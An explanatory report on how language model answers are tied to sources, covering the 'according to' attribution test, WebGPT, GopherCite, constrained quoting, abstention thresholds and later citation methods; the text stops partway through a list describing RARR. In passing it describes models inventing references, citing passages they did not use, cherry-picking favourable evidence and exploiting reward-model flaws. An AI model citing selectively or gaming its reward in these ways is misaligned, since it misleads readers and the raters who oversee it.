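# Verified quotes and citation checks for language model answers

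## What it means for a source to support an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. People use such models to answer questions, but the models write just as fluently when they are wrong. One response is to have the model put a link to a document, or a passage copied from one, beside each statement, so that a person or a second program can check the statement against the source. Most research on this is recent. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 134 relevant papers when they searched in February 2025, and 96 of them dated from 2024.

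Here, a claim is a statement about the world in an answer that a source could confirm or contradict. A citation is a marker that ties a claim to a source, with or without a quoted passage. Almost everything a model writes counts as a claim in this sense. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) calls for a source even for the statement that the Pope is Catholic, because some readers may not know what others find obvious. The paper exempts little besides a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

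### Five questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks whether moderate drinking is healthy, and a system replies that people who drink moderately have a lower risk of dying than people who never drink. As evidence, it links an article in The Washington Times (2024) and quotes the words "moderate alcohol consumption is associated with lower all-cause mortality". The article and the quote are real. The quoted words come from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which had reviewed the evidence for the US Congress.

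Someone checking this reply can ask five separate questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the quote appear in it?
3. Does the passage support the claim?
4. Is the claim true?
5. Is the answer as a whole fair?

A yes to any of these leaves the next one open.

Models that work from memory alone often cite sources that don't exist, even though citing a real source should be the easiest requirement to meet. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, none with web search, to supply it. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of the replies named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the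 lowest rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time; 21.3% of the references it did give were invented.

Such references do appear in published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers. They estimated that papers from 2025 in the four collections they searched contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. This estimate counts only the excess over the error rate from before language models were widely used. The checker can also make mistakes here. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own study, which had failed to resolve 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers. Software that reads references out of PDF files can lose spaces, and an identifier broken this way looks just like an invented one.

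A source can exist without containing the quote attributed to it. If the quote in the drinking example said "cancer" instead of "all-cause", the link would still open a real article, but the article would not contain the quoted words. A program can catch this error with a verbatim check, which compares text to confirm that a quoted passage appears in the named source. Topaz and colleagues reported a related error, in which one model gave the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and the heart with a database number that belongs to an orthodontics paper.

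A quote can be genuine and still not support the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GopherCite, a DeepMind model that quotes its sources. Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered Saturday 17 March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem about closed shops, the crowd at Stradey Park and New Zealand's defeat. Those lines contain no date. The drinking answer is better supported, because the sentence in the newspaper compares moderate drinkers with people who never drink, exactly as the claim does. The support would be weaker if the system had written that moderate drinking *lowers* the risk of dying, because the National Academies found an association, which may have other causes.

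Support does not make a claim true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters accepted the quote as support. The claim about drinking alcohol is a more serious example. In January 2025, a committee of the US health department published a draft review that found a higher risk of death starting at low levels of drinking, according to Healio's *HHS review suggests alcohol use increases the risk for death cancer* (2025). A reader who sees only the newspaper quote would not learn that the claim is disputed.

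A true answer can still mislead if it leaves out relevant findings from its source. Suppose a person asks whether moderate drinking is healthy. *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (This Week in Addiction Medicine, 2025) reports that the National Academies linked moderate drinking to a 16% lower risk of death and also to a 10% higher risk of breast cancer in women. An answer that gives only the first figure can be accurate and still mislead a woman deciding whether to drink.

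### Full and partial support

Most of the research on the five questions is about whether a source supports a claim, and the answer is often between yes and no. A source fully supports a claim when it establishes everything in the claim, and partially supports it when it establishes only part.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a commercial search tool's short answer in which the citations gave full, partial or no support. The user had asked about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence of the answer, with two citations, said that Webb had taken the first ever direct picture of an exoplanet and a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a region where stars form. The first citation was to a NASA page about the first exoplanet confirmed with Webb. It gave no support, because confirming an exoplanet is different from taking a picture of one. The second was to a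 CNN page about Webb's new image of the Pillars of Creation, and it supported only that half of the sentence. Another NASA page fully supported a later sentence about plans to study the next object that arrives from interstellar space.

Several sources can together support a sentence that none of them fully supports alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one source for each benefit. Liu and colleagues argue that a system deserves credit for combining sources in this way. They use such judgements to calculate two scores: citation recall, the share of claims that are fully supported, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support their claims.

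### The "according to" test

Liu and colleagues use a definition of support that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* and named Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Informally, a claim passes if a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the claim filled in.

The formal version adds some machinery. Let *s* be a sentence in an answer, and let *c* be its context, which consists of the conversation so far and the time *t*. Let *P* be the passages to which the system points. The sentence is attributable if four conditions hold:

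1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can tell what *s* means in *c*.
3. That meaning, written out in full as *E(c, s)*, is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand knowing nothing else but the time *t*.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*".

Raters check a source against the written-out meaning *E(c, s)*, which linguists call an explicature. The word "NBC" alone is not a claim that a document could support. As a reply to the question of which network *Days of Our Lives* is on, it means that *Days of Our Lives* is on NBC, and a rater can check that. In another example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was at its release, and the system replies that he was 25. The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The test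 allows simple inference, so a passage with his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the claim even though the number 25 does not appear in it. The context also has to include the time, because what a sentence claims can depend on when it is said. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true today.

Rashkin and colleagues had raters apply the test in two stages. A rater first saw the question and the answer without the source, and judged whether the answer made sense. The rater then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported *all* of the information in the answer. Hiding the source at first mattered because raters who can see it tend to forgive a vague answer and fill in what is missing.

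An answer fails if its source supports only part of it. For example, one system answered "late 1904" when asked when the New York subway opened, but its source gave only the year 1904. Another failing answer listed six basketball players as four-time winners of the All-Star MVP award, when the source credits two of them with four awards and the others with three. An answer also fails if its wording is misleading or it omits important context. The test therefore protects the cited source from misrepresentation, but it doesn't cover what other sources contain.

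People judge support fairly consistently. On one set of conversational questions, pairs of raters reached the same verdict 89% of the time. On a sample of 50 items that two of the researchers also judged, the raters agreed with them 78% of the time. Many of the disagreements were about small ambiguities in reference, such as whether a document that mentions only "mayer" supports an answer about John Mayer. The researchers tended to be stricter than the raters in these cases.

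Rashkin and colleagues deliberately kept truth out of the test. They told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left source quality to a separate evaluation. Contradictory claims can therefore both pass. "Moderate drinkers have a lower risk of death" passes if it cites the National Academies' finding, and the opposite claim passes if it cites the health department's draft. True claims can also fail. One answer in their data correctly dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the cited passage about Liverpool Football Club did not include the year.

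It is better for raters to judge only whether the source supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. If they had to judge truth, each would bring different background knowledge, and a bad score would not show the builder whether the model had misread a good source or faithfully repeated a bad one. Combining the two questions does not reliably keep falsehoods out either. Menick and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, but raters still accepted "wings". Rashkin and colleagues describe their own check as "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right.

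### How a model answers from retrieved documents

Most systems that cite sources search for documents before writing an answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. A search engine takes the user's question and returns a few documents. The system places passages from them in the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model then writes its answer word by word, with each word depending on the question, the passages and the words already written. As Schreieder and colleagues point out, the standard design has no way to refer back to the documents, so builders must add one, for instance by numbering the passages and asking the model to put the number after each claim.

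Giving the model the source text makes a large difference. Rashkin and colleagues compared versions of T5, a small language model by today's standards, on the same kind of questions. When the model received the relevant document, 87% to 88% of its understandable answers passed the "according to" test, compared with 22% to 25% when it did not.

Even with the document, about one answer in eight failed, because nothing in the procedure confines the model to the passages. The passages influence the next word, but so does what the model learned in training, which researchers call its parametric memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that even strong models often ignore retrieved text that conflicts with this memory.

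In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory rather than from the passages they are given. They took a fact that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, typically a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact could only have got it from memory. The six models tested did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified. The four larger models still cited passages for 89% to 100% of these claims, even though those passages no longer contained the original fact.

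These were small open models, of at most about 15 billion parameters, so the rates do not transfer to the leading commercial systems. The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. With unaltered documents, the model's memory will often agree with the passage, and the reader then gets a correct claim and a fitting citation. But commercial systems also generate citation markers as text, so a marker does not prove that the passage contains the claim.

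Besides making errors from memory, a model can misstate what it has just read. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a model that searched the web and collected quotes before writing an answer. They report that its errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, and seldom wild inventions.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text or add things that are not in it. This matches the distinction between truth and support. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* that retrieval can effectively reduce factual errors, but that statements unfaithful to the documents remain.

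### Why overseers ask for sources

Citations help the people who train and supervise models as well as readers. Trainers improve a model by having human raters judge its answers, and a rater given a claim about tax law or immunology without sources must either trust it or research it. Nakano and colleagues required their model to collect references for this reason. They argue that it is much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports a claim than to judge an arbitrary claim without them. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking a claim against sources, so raters agree more often and each rating is more informative.

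A short quote makes the rater's work even easier. A rater given only a link to a long page has to find the relevant sentence, so Menick and colleagues had their model extract the passage to help raters judge support faster.

Comparing a claim with a passage takes a rater less work than surveying the evidence, but the rater sees only the evidence that the model selected. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick, that is, to cite only the evidence that favours one conclusion.

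## Training a model to quote its sources: WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI trained WebGPT to quote its sources in 2021, and DeepMind published GopherCite, which does the same, a few months later in 2022. Both companies started with a large model that answered from memory, gave it access to a search engine, and used human ratings to teach it to support its answers with passages from the web. Their methods otherwise differ at almost every step, and the differences affect what a reader can conclude from a quote.

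### WebGPT's text browser

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose largest variant has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model can only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-based web browser for it. At each step, a program gives the model a summary containing the question, the quotes collected so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model replies with one command. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or end the browsing. The program carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only record of its earlier steps.

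In one example, the question is how to train the crows in a neighbourhood to bring gifts. After four actions, the model has 96 left, and the summary lists a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quote and a return to the search results. According to the quote, crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.

To quote a page, the model writes the Quote command followed by the passage to save. The program looks for that passage in the text of the current page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If it finds a match, it stores the passage with the page's title and domain name. This check keeps a sentence that the model has misquoted or made up from becoming a reference. For a long passage, the model can write just the start and end.

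Browsing stops when the model ends it or runs out of actions or room for references. The program then shows the model the question and the numbered quotes, and the model writes its answer from these. It no longer has access to the pages, so anything it did not quote is available only from its training.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so OpenAI hired 56 contractors to demonstrate them. The contractors researched and answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser, producing about 6,000 demonstrations at roughly 15 minutes each. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two model-written answers to the same question. Each comparison took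 about ten minutes, for a total of around 3,600 hours.

References made it feasible for contractors to compare answers without doing their own research. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and they gave most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make the ratings more accurate and less noisy. Contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with researchers on 74%. The paper gives no matching figure for answers without references, so it does not show how much of this agreement was due to the references.

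In the first of several stages, OpenAI trained the model to imitate the demonstrators by predicting the commands they had issued. This taught it to browse, but a model that only imitates people is unlikely to get much better than they are.

OpenAI then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people will find an answer. It reads a question and an answer with its references, and gives a single score. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

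1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Such a score can be used in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answering model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged, but the system answers the same question *n* times and gives the user the highest-scoring answer. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. The figure was 58% for reinforcement learning, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n did better because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and let the reward model score the results afterward. Reinforcement learning is also more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward model.

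### What people preferred

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. This was a fair test because the demonstrators had used the same browser and followed similar instructions. A model that only imitated them would not be expected to pass 50%, which suggests that using the comparisons improved the answers beyond what imitation would achieve.

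Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters, who got only brief instructions. They consider this result less meaningful than the first one because the raters had no references to check, the two kinds of answer differed in style, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

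Both percentages measure preference. An answer can win because it is clearer or more useful than its rival, so a 56% win rate doesn't measure how many of the answers' claims were supported by a passage. DeepMind set out to measure this support with GopherCite.

### GopherCite's claim, title and quote

GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which announced the system, shows how both models answered when asked how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but 1936 is wrong. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the correct years.

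Each GopherCite response has a claim, the title of a document and a quote from that document, in that order. The model writes all three as one string, with percent signs and brackets marking where each part begins and ends. A program can then split the string and display the claim and the quote in separate boxes. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quote is the sentence in which the article introduces the show's characters.

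A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a response is a product of two factors:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents).

GopherCite first writes an answer and then finds a quote to support it. In the AXRP interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), the host worried that this trains a model to produce convincing-sounding evidence for whatever it has just said. Irving, one of GopherCite's developers, replied that the model reads the document before it answers, so one at least knows which text it had read.

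### Constrained sampling

A model that quotes by generating text can misquote its source. After a short round of training, the largest GopherCite model produced perfect quotes about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining errors, DeepMind used constrained sampling, which limits what the model can write next.

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Gopher has 32,000 of them. Normally the system can pick any token, with high scores more likely to win. In GopherCite, a small program keeps track of which part of the response the model is writing:

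- Within the claim, it allows any token.
- Within the title, it allows only tokens that reproduce the title of one of the supplied documents.
- Within the quote, it allows only tokens that follow the wording of the supplied documents, or that end the quote.

Before picking each token of a quote, the system blocks every token that would not continue a matching passage in the source. Suppose the quote so far reads "Lake Placid hosted the Winter", and the only matching passage continues with "Olympics". The model cannot write "Games", however high that word's score. The developers describe their implementation as a prototype. During reinforcement learning, they also subtracted points for quotes or titles that did not match the source.

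Menick and colleagues started the model off with hand-written examples, some of which join two fragments of a document with an ellipsis. Each fragment can be verbatim while the omitted words change the meaning, so someone checking a shortened quote should read what the ellipsis leaves out.

The constraint also doesn't make the model choose a relevant passage. As a baseline, the researchers gave the original Gopher a few examples of the format and applied constrained sampling, which was meant to keep the quotes genuine. Raters found only 20.7% of its answers to ELI5 questions both reasonable and supported by the quote.

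Small models still make mistakes when copying text. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models mainly erred by replacing a word in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative, or by copying past the end of the passage. The researchers added a component that detects when the model starts copying, proposes a stretch of the source, and adjusts the scores of the proposed tokens where the model is highly uncertain about the next token. This raised the share of exact matches by about 35% relative to the unaided models. GopherCite's constraint would prevent the first kind of error but not the second, because every word of an overlong quote is still in the source.

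### How DeepMind trained GopherCite

OpenAI had paid people to write demonstrations. DeepMind instead showed Gopher a few sample responses, had it generate tens of thousands of candidates, and kept about 5,000 that paid raters had approved as training examples.

For each response, the raters judged whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable, on-topic reply) and whether it was supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They also said which of two responses they preferred.

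A response can pass one test, plausibility or support, and fail the other. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the Castleford Tigers. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, since the sentence mentions the team but not the river or the county. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quote supports this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why, and the raters marked it as implausible.

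In DeepMind's first round of rater screening, 100 people judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged, and only 24 agreed with the researchers often enough to stay. The pool eventually grew to 113. Raters saw the claim, the document's title and the quote, but no web address, and DeepMind told them not to look anything up.

Training then went through a loop:

1. Collect responses from the best current models and have people rate them.
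2. Train the answering model on responses that raters found both plausible and supported.
3. Train a reward model on the preferences.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the answering model's reward scores.
5. Start again with the improved models.

DeepMind ran this loop four times on questions with short answers and twice more on ELI5 questions, which need longer explanations. The final reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 33,242 comparisons. The researchers built 5,817 of these from a fact-checking dataset, partly by pairing a claim with random sentences instead of its real evidence. This gave the reward model clear examples of quotes that don't support the claim.

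GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and retrieves up to ten pages. The model cycles through the pages, writing each answer from a single page, until it has, for example, 64 answers. The reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. WebGPT uses the same best-of-n selection, which Menick and colleagues call reranking. In GopherCite, this selection also chooses the source, because different answers come from different pages.

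### Results on two small sets of questions

DeepMind tested GopherCite on two sets of questions. The first came from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google, most of them with short factual answers. The second came from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of responses that raters found both plausible and supported, with 90% confidence intervals. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

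| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own answer and evidence paragraph | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |
| Dataset's answer with the most similar sentence from the article | 51.3 ± 7.7 | – |
| FiD-DPR, a leading question-answering system of the time | 58.3 ± 7.6 | – |
| Gopher with examples, evidence found by text matching | – | 42.1 ± 7.4 |
| Gopher with examples, constrained sampling | – | 20.7 ± 6.1 |
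| GopherCite, supervised training, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| GopherCite, supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |

The best version scored 80% on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5. Most of the improvement came from reranking, which raised the supervised model's score by about 30 points on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning improved the first answer on both datasets, but the supervised model scored higher on Natural Questions when both had 64 attempts. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

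Raters accepted about five in six of the dataset's own answers, even though people had selected the paragraphs used as evidence. That rate is a useful ceiling for GopherCite, whose 80% is within the margin of error of it.

The intervals are wide because the question sets are small. For a share *p* of *n* questions, the half-width of a 90% interval is 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 115, that is 6.1 points, so the true rate for such questions could easily be 75% or 85%. The researchers chose 64 and 16 attempts because those numbers gave the best results in these same tests, which may inflate the scores a little.

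The questions were also easier than average to answer with support from sources. For ELI5, the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very short nor very long. They acknowledge that this favours well-posed questions that sources can answer. The filter also meant that GopherCite was compared with stronger Reddit answers, and raters preferred its answers to these 42.9% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with WebGPT's 69%, because the two evaluations used different questions, Reddit answers and instructions to raters.

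DeepMind's announcement said participants found that GopherCite answered fact-seeking questions "correctly" about 80% of the time, but the raters had judged whether answers were plausible and supported. When the AXRP host asked how many of the plausible, supported answers were actually correct, Irving said the team had no good estimate. He thought false ones were quite infrequent, though both systems did much worse on questions built around popular misconceptions.

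### Declining to answer

GopherCite's answering model always produces an answer, but the system shows the best answer only if its reward score reaches a threshold set by the developers. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know". Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions and do better on those it answers.

When the system attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of plausible and supported answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. The reward score worked better for choosing which questions to attempt than the probability that the answering model gave to its own text.

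Refusing to answer some questions removes good answers as well as bad ones. If the system attempts all 115 Natural Questions, about 92 answers are good and 23 are bad. If it attempts 70% of them, it gives about 80 answers, of which 72 are good and 8 are bad. The 35 refusals therefore remove roughly 15 bad answers and 20 good ones. On ELI5, the 36 refusals remove about 23 bad answers and 13 good ones. On both datasets, the system removes about twice as many bad answers as it would by refusing at random, but on Natural Questions more than half of the refusals are unnecessary.

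Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad answer is. Suppose a good answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a bad answer loses *k* points. On Natural Questions, refusing is worthwhile if 15*k* is more than 20, so a bad answer has to do at least a third more harm than a good one does good. On ELI5, the break-even value of *k* is about 0.6. Developers would set different thresholds for a medical service and a trivia game, and they could do so without retraining the model.

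When the threshold let it skip hard questions, GopherCite scored higher on Natural Questions than the dataset's own answers, which covered every question. People would presumably also have scored higher if they could have skipped the hard ones.

As an alternative, researchers have since trained the model itself to say "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They measured coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Reporting only one of these can mislead. For example, a system that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right makes few errors but is hardly useful, and one that answers 80% and gets 90% right might do just as well if it kept only its most confident answers.

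They therefore compared methods at equal coverage, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, a method that trains the model to abstain, made fewer errors than a threshold applied to the untrained model. With a good confidence estimate, however, the two methods were equally good at selecting questions to decline. For both, the original model got about 84% of the declined questions wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. When the researchers trained a model for accuracy and then applied a threshold, its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin is small, but the threshold can be adjusted after training, while TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. These results support the design of GopherCite,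 which also combines a trained answering model with a separate threshold.

### The two designs compared

| Choice | WebGPT | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Learns to search, click and scroll | Forwards the user's question to Google once |
| Text available when answering | The quotes it has collected | A long extract from a search result |
| Order | Quotes first, then the answer | Answer first, then the quote |
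| Evidence | Several quotes | One quote |
| First training examples | Human demonstrations | Model responses that raters approved |
| Keeping quotes verbatim | Matches each quote against the page | Blocks words that are not in the source |
| Declining | The model can end without answering | Threshold on the reward score |
| Main result | How often people prefer its answers | How often its answers are plausible and supported |

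WebGPT learned how to search, which makes it more flexible than GopherCite. If the first results are poor, it can rephrase the query or follow a link, and it can combine what it finds on several pages. GopherCite searches once, using the user's own words, and if no page has the answer, it can at best decline to answer. This simpler design needed no browsing demonstrations and let its developers concentrate on how well the model reads a long document.

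The number of quotes affects both what a system can say and how easily someone can check it. With one claim and one quote, a rater makes only one comparison, which let DeepMind measure how often the quote supported the claim. A WebGPT answer can run to several paragraphs and draw on five quotes, so a rater has to match each claim with the right quotes. But one quote often isn't enough. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations to establish. Irving said the team used a single quote to isolate one skill, and planned to add several quotes and a second model that could reply with quotes of its own.

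WebGPT collects its quotes before it writes, so the main danger is that the answer misstates them. Because GopherCite writes its answer first, there may be no passage in the document that really supports it, and the model then has to quote the closest one.

### What the reward model did not see

GopherCite's reward model took the question, the answer and the selected quote as input, but not the document that the quote came from. Menick and colleagues left the document out so that the reward model had the same information as the human raters, whose judgements it was learning to predict.

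So the score cannot depend on anything else in the document. The review of alcohol research, for example, linked moderate drinking to a lower risk of death but also to a higher risk of breast cancer in women. An answer that quotes only the first finding would get the same score if the review did not contain the second. Training therefore does not reward the model for including the second finding, and may penalise it for doing so, since the raters' instructions favoured shorter evidence.

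The reward model also can't detect disagreement between sources. Suppose one search result says a drug works and another says it does not. GopherCite writes some answers from the first page and some from the second, and the reward model scores each answer alongside only its own quote. If the first page has the more convincing quote, the user gets that answer with no sign that the search also found the opposite.

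WebGPT's reward model had much the same limitation, because it received the references WebGPT had collected but not the pages WebGPT had visited or passed over. Several quotes can include more contrary evidence than one, but only if the answering model collects it.

The AXRP host suggested showing raters all the search results, but noted that each rating would then take much longer and leave more room for mistakes. Irving answered that a model could do part of the reading, for example by detecting that an explanation leaves something out and pointing the rater to that one gap.

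## When sources are attached, and whether they shaped the answer

WebGPT collected quotes and then wrote its answer, while GopherCite wrote its answer and then picked a quote. Developers still have to choose whether a system selects passages before writing, cites them as it writes, or looks for them afterward. This choice affects how precise the citations are, how good the answer is, and how likely it is that a cited passage influenced the claim beside it.

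### Selecting passages before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divided the work into three steps. The model first copies out the spans of text that bear on the question, some of them shorter than a sentence. It then sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write. Finally, it writes the sentences in order. If *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the group of spans for the next sentence and *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ are the sentences so far, the model looks for the sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ that maximizes

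P(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁).

Each group of spans then serves as the citation for its sentence. A program searches the documents for every copied span and drops any it can't find, so the citations always point to real text.

The researchers compared a version of this method with a model that cites whole documents as it writes an answer. When the models answered questions, human raters found 94.4% of this method's sentences fully supported, against 87.6% for the other model. Checking an answer took the raters 35 seconds instead of 59, because the cited text for a sentence averaged 48 tokens instead of 2,153.

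On summaries of several news articles, checking was again faster (22 seconds instead of 47), but only 79.9% of sentences were fully supported, compared with 89.3%. A whole document is more likely than a short span to contain everything in a sentence. About 42% of the sentences without full support were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited span or in the next one. The text around the selected spans is still in the model's input while it writes, so its answer can include details that the citation leaves out.

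The method is also slower because it needs several model calls, and a mistake in one step can carry over into the next. If the model overlooks a relevant passage in the selection step, later steps are unlikely to recover it.

### Citing while writing

A system can number the passages and ask the model to cite a passage number after each claim. This takes almost no work to build, but the model can still leave out a number or write the wrong one.

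In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) numbered every sentence of a long document, so that a model could write "[6-8]" to cite sentences six to eight. A program can look these up and show the reader their exact wording. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score the results. Their main measure of citations was F1, which combines citation precision *P* and citation recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

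F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. They also compared the correctness of each answer with the same model's correctness when it did not have to cite anything. The table shows four of the strategies they tried with one model, GLM-4.

| Strategy | Citation F1 | Correctness retained | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole document, cite while writing | 65.4 | 95% | 169 |
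| Read only retrieved sentences, cite while writing | 79.1 | 79% | 48 |
| Write first, then look for support in the whole document | 57.3 | 100% | 147 |
| Write first, then retrieve passages and narrow them to sentences | 65.8 | 100% | 89 |

When the model read only the retrieved sentences, its citations were the most accurate but its answers were the worst. Correctness on government report summaries fell to 44% of its usual level, likely because a summary has to cover the whole report. Adding citations after the answer was written did not make the answers worse, because the model changed only the citation markers.

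Training can remove much of this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues used the last strategy in the table to produce 44,600 examples, then used them to train two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to write answers and citations together. The models scored 72.0 and 69.2 on citation F1, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o. Their answers were also 7% and 9% more correct than those of the same models trained on the examples without citations. Zhang and colleagues think the sentence numbers help a model keep track of which parts of a document it has covered.

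However, the models learned where to place citations from training examples in which the citations were added to finished answers and so played no part in producing them.

### Pointers into supplied documents

Some companies now build citation into the APIs for their models. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such feature for Claude. The developer supplies documents, and the system divides them into sentences. Claude writes its citations in a compact standard format, and a program converts each one into a location and a copy of the text found there. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the words "the grass is green" in the answer come with a copy of the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20.

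In its documentation in May 2026, Anthropic guaranteed that Claude's citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". These pointers prevent invented sources and misquotations, as constrained sampling did for GopherCite. The software developer Simon Willison called copied quotes a relatively robust protection against hallucinated details, because users can confirm that the quoted text came from the documents. But Claude can cite a sentence that does not support what it wrote.

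Claude can also omit citations entirely. Anthropic warns developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has a citation, because the system does not guarantee one. A prompt that demands only JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none. The feature handles only text, so it can't cite a scanned page unless a program can extract the words. It costs little because the input becomes only slightly longer and developers do not pay for the quoted text as output. In Anthropic's own tests, the feature had higher citation recall and precision than prompting alone. Developers still have to find and supply the right documents.

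### Finding sources after writing

A builder can also leave the writing model alone and look for sources once it has finished. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used a second model to research and correct a finished text:

1. The model writes search queries that cover everything in the text that needs checking.
2. For each query, the system retrieves five web pages and keeps the most relevant passage of four sentences.
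3. The model decides whether the passage and the text give the same answer to the query.
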